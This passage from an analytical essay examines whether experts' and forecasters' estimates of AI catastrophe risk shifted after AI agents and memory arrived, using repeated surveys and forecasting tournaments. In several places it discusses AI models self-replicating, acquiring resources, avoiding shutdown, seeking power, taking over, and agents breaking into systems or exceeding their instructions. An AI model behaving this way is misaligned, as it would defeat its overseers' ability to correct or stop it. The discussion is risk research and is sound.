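| 90% | 4.5% | 5% | One ninth |

A survey would easily detect the fivefold increase but would probably miss the increase of one ninth. People like round numbers, so someone whose real estimate rose from 4.5% to 5% may well write 5% both times. Flat estimates are therefore evidence against a large hidden discount but can't rule out a small one, and the same arithmetic applies to memory.

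### Three surveys with the same median

The longest series of repeated surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that in 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were the same each time. One question, as quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), was how likely it is that the long-run effect of advanced AI will be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

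| Survey | Total respondents | Median answer | Products at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | No general chatbots |
| Mid-2022 | 738 | 5% | Just before ChatGPT |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | ChatGPT, plugins and Auto-GPT, but no ChatGPT memory |

AI Impacts also asked more directly how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered in 2023, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Some very high estimates raised the mean. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that a majority gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 5% chance, as in 2022. Between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending on which of four questions they answered.

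The researchers did change their minds about timing. In 2022 they thought there was an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and a year later they moved that date to 2047. So the survey could pick up a reaction to a dramatic year in AI, yet the median for catastrophe stayed at 5%. This is fairly good evidence that the passivity of AI systems had not greatly lowered the typical researcher's estimate of the risk. It is weaker than three identical medians suggest, because 5% is a popular answer and other answers could shift on either side of it without changing the median.

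Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He thought the questions were written from the perspective of people who already see AI as an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only about 14% of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited answered. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts responds to critics that it uses several framings because answers are sensitive to them, and that in 2023 it looked up the demographics of many people who hadn't responded. Dietterich's objection is more serious for the 5% figure than for the trend, since a slanted question would probably slant the answers in each survey.

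The bigger problem is that this series ends too early. The 2023 survey came after the first crude agents but before ChatGPT had memory and well before OpenClaw. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer results in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied on July 30, 2025 that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon. But Kauk (2026) still used the 2023 answers as the human benchmark this November in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Kauk asked 241 language models the same question, and their median answer was 10%. Models learn from what people have written, so their answers can't replace a new survey of researchers. This leaves no good before-and-after series from AI researchers for memory.

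### Forecasters before ChatGPT and after OpenClaw

The Forecasting Research Institute has data from before and after agents and memory arrived. It ran a tournament on existential risks from June to October 2022, ending just before ChatGPT's release. The participants were 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record on short-term questions (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). They estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters.

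The institute asked a newer panel about a catastrophe of the same size between May 19 and June 10, 2026, when agents with memory were on sale. This time it asked for separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress. The median experts' answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), are set beside those of the 2022 experts here:

| Catastrophe by | 2022 | 2026, if progress is slow | 2026, if progress is rapid |
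|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 12% | 2% | 10% |

The 2026 results don't include an overall estimate, but we can work out a range for it. If each expert thinks rapid progress is the most dangerous case and slow progress the least, that expert's overall estimate lies between their estimates for those two cases. The median overall estimate for 2100 must then be between 2% and 10%, below the 2022 figure of 12%. For 2030, the 2022 figure falls within the new range.

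These estimates show no sign of a jump, but they don't show that experts have become less worried either, because the two groups consisted of different people. The 2022 tournament recruited some of its experts from think tanks that study existential risk, while the later panel of 339 experts also includes economists and people from industry. That difference could easily explain a fall from 12% to 10% or less, and it could also hide a rise.

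The slow scenario describes AI as only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The scenarios differ in AI's skill as well as in how much it does by itself, so the fivefold gap between 2% and 10% can't be attributed to either difference in particular.

The same panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, which fit the kind of overreach agents have already shown. The institute had no earlier answers to compare with these.

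### What would change a skeptic's mind

In April and May 2023, the institute also asked forecasters how their estimates would change if particular things happened. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people skeptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff and others in the effective altruism community. The participants read each other's arguments, debated them on video calls and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

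Over eight weeks, the skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or almost no economy for at least a million years.

The project began on April 1, two days after Auto-GPT came out, so the 22 participants were forecasting as the first popular agent spread. None of the concerned participants raised their estimates, and six lowered them. Three of the six said that governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously than they had expected. Another had thought more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. A fifth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, which isn't a catastrophe under the study's definition if enough people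 survive. The sixth gave no reason. Nobody in this group appears to have seen the arrival of agents as evidence of greater risk.

One of the forecasting questions comes closest to measuring how much weight people gave to agency. It was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside a controlled setting.

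| Median answer | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators reach this conclusion | 1% | 25% |
| Risk of catastrophe before knowing | 0.1% | 25% |
| Risk if they do | 1% | 25% |
| Risk if they don't | 0.1% | 22.78% |

The skeptics' estimate would rise tenfold, but only to 1%, a twenty-fifth of the concerned group's. The increase is the strongest sign in any of these forecasts that low estimates rested partly on AI's limits. The skeptics would still have their other reasons for doubt, which were that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is very hard, and that 2100 is too soon.

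The concerned group's median would not rise, though its members disagreed. One would add ten percentage points because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem by 2030. The medians also don't show that anyone whose estimate would rise if the evaluators reached this conclusion has to lower it if they didn't. One concerned participant, called Yael in the report, started at 22.9% and would go up to 30.5% if they did and down to 19.4% if they didn't. Blake, a skeptic, would go up only from 0.196% to 0.22% if they did.

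The tenfold figure isn't very stable. Participants had also spent about ten minutes on a nearly identical question, and in that version the skeptics' median would rise to only 0.25%. They spent about an hour on the version in the table, so those answers are probably more considered. But the median of 11 people's answers can change a lot when one or two of them revise their estimates.

A positive answer would also require much more than a system that acts on its own. GPT-4 failed to replicate even with tools, and an OpenClaw agent that sorts its owner's email wouldn't meet the condition. Self-replication, which Pan and colleagues reported in 2025, wouldn't be enough either, because models would also have to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The skeptics were saying how they would react to highly capable agents, so the agents people can buy have not necessarily given them a reason to change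 their estimates.

One skeptic did rely directly on AI staying passive. Participants had considered whether, by 2030, at least four peer-reviewed studies would show AI models pursuing the kinds of subgoals that the classic argument predicts, such as acquiring resources. A participant called Gus thought this was quite likely but wasn't alarmed. "To me this just means AI will not be trusted to be agentic," Gus wrote, as Rosenberg and colleagues report. Gus was assuming that people would respond to evidence of danger by keeping AI passive. So far, companies have kept selling agents despite published reports of agents breaking into real systems. Gus's low risk estimate should now be higher if it depended much on this assumption, but a short comment doesn't show whether it did.

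None of the questions with forecasts reported in the study seems to have been about memory. The participants and organizers proposed about 250 questions that might change people's minds, so if any were about persistent memory, they weren't selected. This suggests that in 2023 neither side thought statelessness was keeping the risk down.

### Sooner is not the same as more dangerous

Forecasts of how soon advanced AI will arrive need to be kept separate from forecasts of how dangerous it will be, although people often treat an earlier arrival as a greater danger. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Yet the two groups' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150.

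The two groups disagreed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a large fall in population or well-being, the concerned group gave 40% and the skeptics gave 30%. Any question with a deadline partly measures timing, so a skeptic who came to expect powerful AI centuries earlier might raise an estimate for 2100 a great deal without thinking AI any more dangerous in the long run.

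The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has the best repeated measurement from the period when agents became popular, though it also doesn't measure the risk of catastrophe. It compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in the summer of 2025, and again between April 20 and May 11, 2026, when asked how important AI would be by 2040. OpenClaw and models with built-in computer use came out between the two rounds. On a ten-level scale by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

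The same people answered the same question both times, so the change is real and not an effect of new participants. It is modest, since 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer. It is also weak evidence about risk. In the later round, 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. An equally careful comparison for catastrophe would be very useful, but the institute's 2026 results don't include one.

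### People who explained their estimates

A few people have published estimates with their reasons, which can show why an estimate moved when a survey median can't. Holden Karnofsky is the most useful of them because he began as a proponent of tool AI and now works at Anthropic. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, he put the odds of a good outcome at about 50% or better, even if humanity handles AI badly. He isn't a neutral judge, because he has a large financial interest in Anthropic through his wife, one of its founders.

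Karnofsky had become more hopeful over the previous few years. He had once thought that AI might quickly pass human level, but developers had by then had more than two years to study systems that were smart enough to be interesting but too weak to take over. He had also expected companies to train AI systems by rewarding them for results on long, open-ended tasks, such as making money by any means, which he thought would teach them to seek power. Instead, companies were getting surprisingly far by training on short tasks with clear answers.

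When the interviewer asked whether the growth of reinforcement learning had worried him, Karnofsky said he had already allowed for it: "I think I had it overly priced in." The formula above holds *r* fixed, so the arrival of agents can't lower an estimate. But if a forecaster expected agents trained in a very dangerous way and milder ones arrive, *r* falls, so the arrival of agents could improve Karnofsky's estimate.

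His reasons could still go out of date. He said that training tasks would probably get longer and that he didn't know whether the easy approach would keep working. He was also reassured that nobody had seen models set loose in an environment try to make copies of themselves that people couldn't shut down, or move money into their own accounts. The incidents of 2026, which came after the interview, don't include a clear case of either, but they do show models going further beyond their instructions than he described.

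Karnofsky's odds can't be compared with his 2012 figure of over 90%, which assumed an all-powerful agent. Other well-known forecasters' estimates are also hard to compare over time. Daniel Kokotajlo gave an overall estimate of 65% when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. According to the summary of a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he expects AI takeover by default and gives roughly 25–30% odds to a better future. Even if every other outcome counts as catastrophe, his estimate rose only to 70–75%, and the change of question may explain the entire rise. Paul Christiano has put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, according to Longterm Wiki, but a single estimate can't show a trend.

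No one in these cases cited agents or memory as the reason for a higher estimate. Carlsmith raised his estimate in 2022, too early for either to be the cause. The closest exception is Anthropic's higher risk rating in August 2026, but the reported reason was how its agents had behaved, not their ability to act.

### What else was changing

A clear jump in 2026 would still have been hard to interpret, because models were becoming more skilled while they gained memory and tools. METR measures the longest software task a model can complete with 80% success, with length defined as the time a human expert needs. In the spring of 2026, the institute's median expert expected the best result on METR's measure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before that round had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. Someone who became more worried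 that month might have been reacting to the speed of progress rather than to what agents are allowed to do.

Who answers a survey can change the average risk estimate far more than any effect of agents. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event began, while AI researchers had given 16.2% to a similar question in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists AI progress since 2023 as one possible reason for the gap, along with the self-selected audience and a change in wording. The data cannot separate these explanations. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who know least about safety research are also the least concerned. If interest in agents brings more people like those in either group into a survey, the average can move even if nobody has changed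 their mind.

Risk estimates also depend on how the question is worded. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the mean from the 2023 researcher survey as 14.4%, not 16.2%, because its figure is for the risk within 100 years. The difference is 1.8 percentage points, or one ninth of 16.2. If a forecaster had been 90% sure that agents were coming, their arrival could change the forecaster's estimate by no more than that proportion.

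Public forecasting sites avoid some of these problems because a question can keep the same wording for years while people update their answers. Forecasters on Metaculus once put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 4%, but one estimate can't show a change. A full history would show whether the crowd's estimate moved around a particular release, but not why. The crowd also changes as people join and leave.

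Watching real agents could also teach forecasters about the risk without changing their best guess. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research center at Georgetown University, compares estimating AI risk to rolling a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six. The center argues that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk, and that a single probability doesn't show how much is unknown. Evidence from agents might rule out some of the most optimistic and pessimistic possibilities but leave the best guess at 5%. The AI Impacts surveys would then show no change, even though forecasters had learned a lot.

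Rosenberg and colleagues may therefore have already set up the most useful comparison. Their participants wrote down in advance how much a finding about self-replicating AI would change their minds, and the question closes on December 31, 2030. If evaluators reach that conclusion before then, someone can ask the skeptics again and see whether their estimates have moved to 1%.
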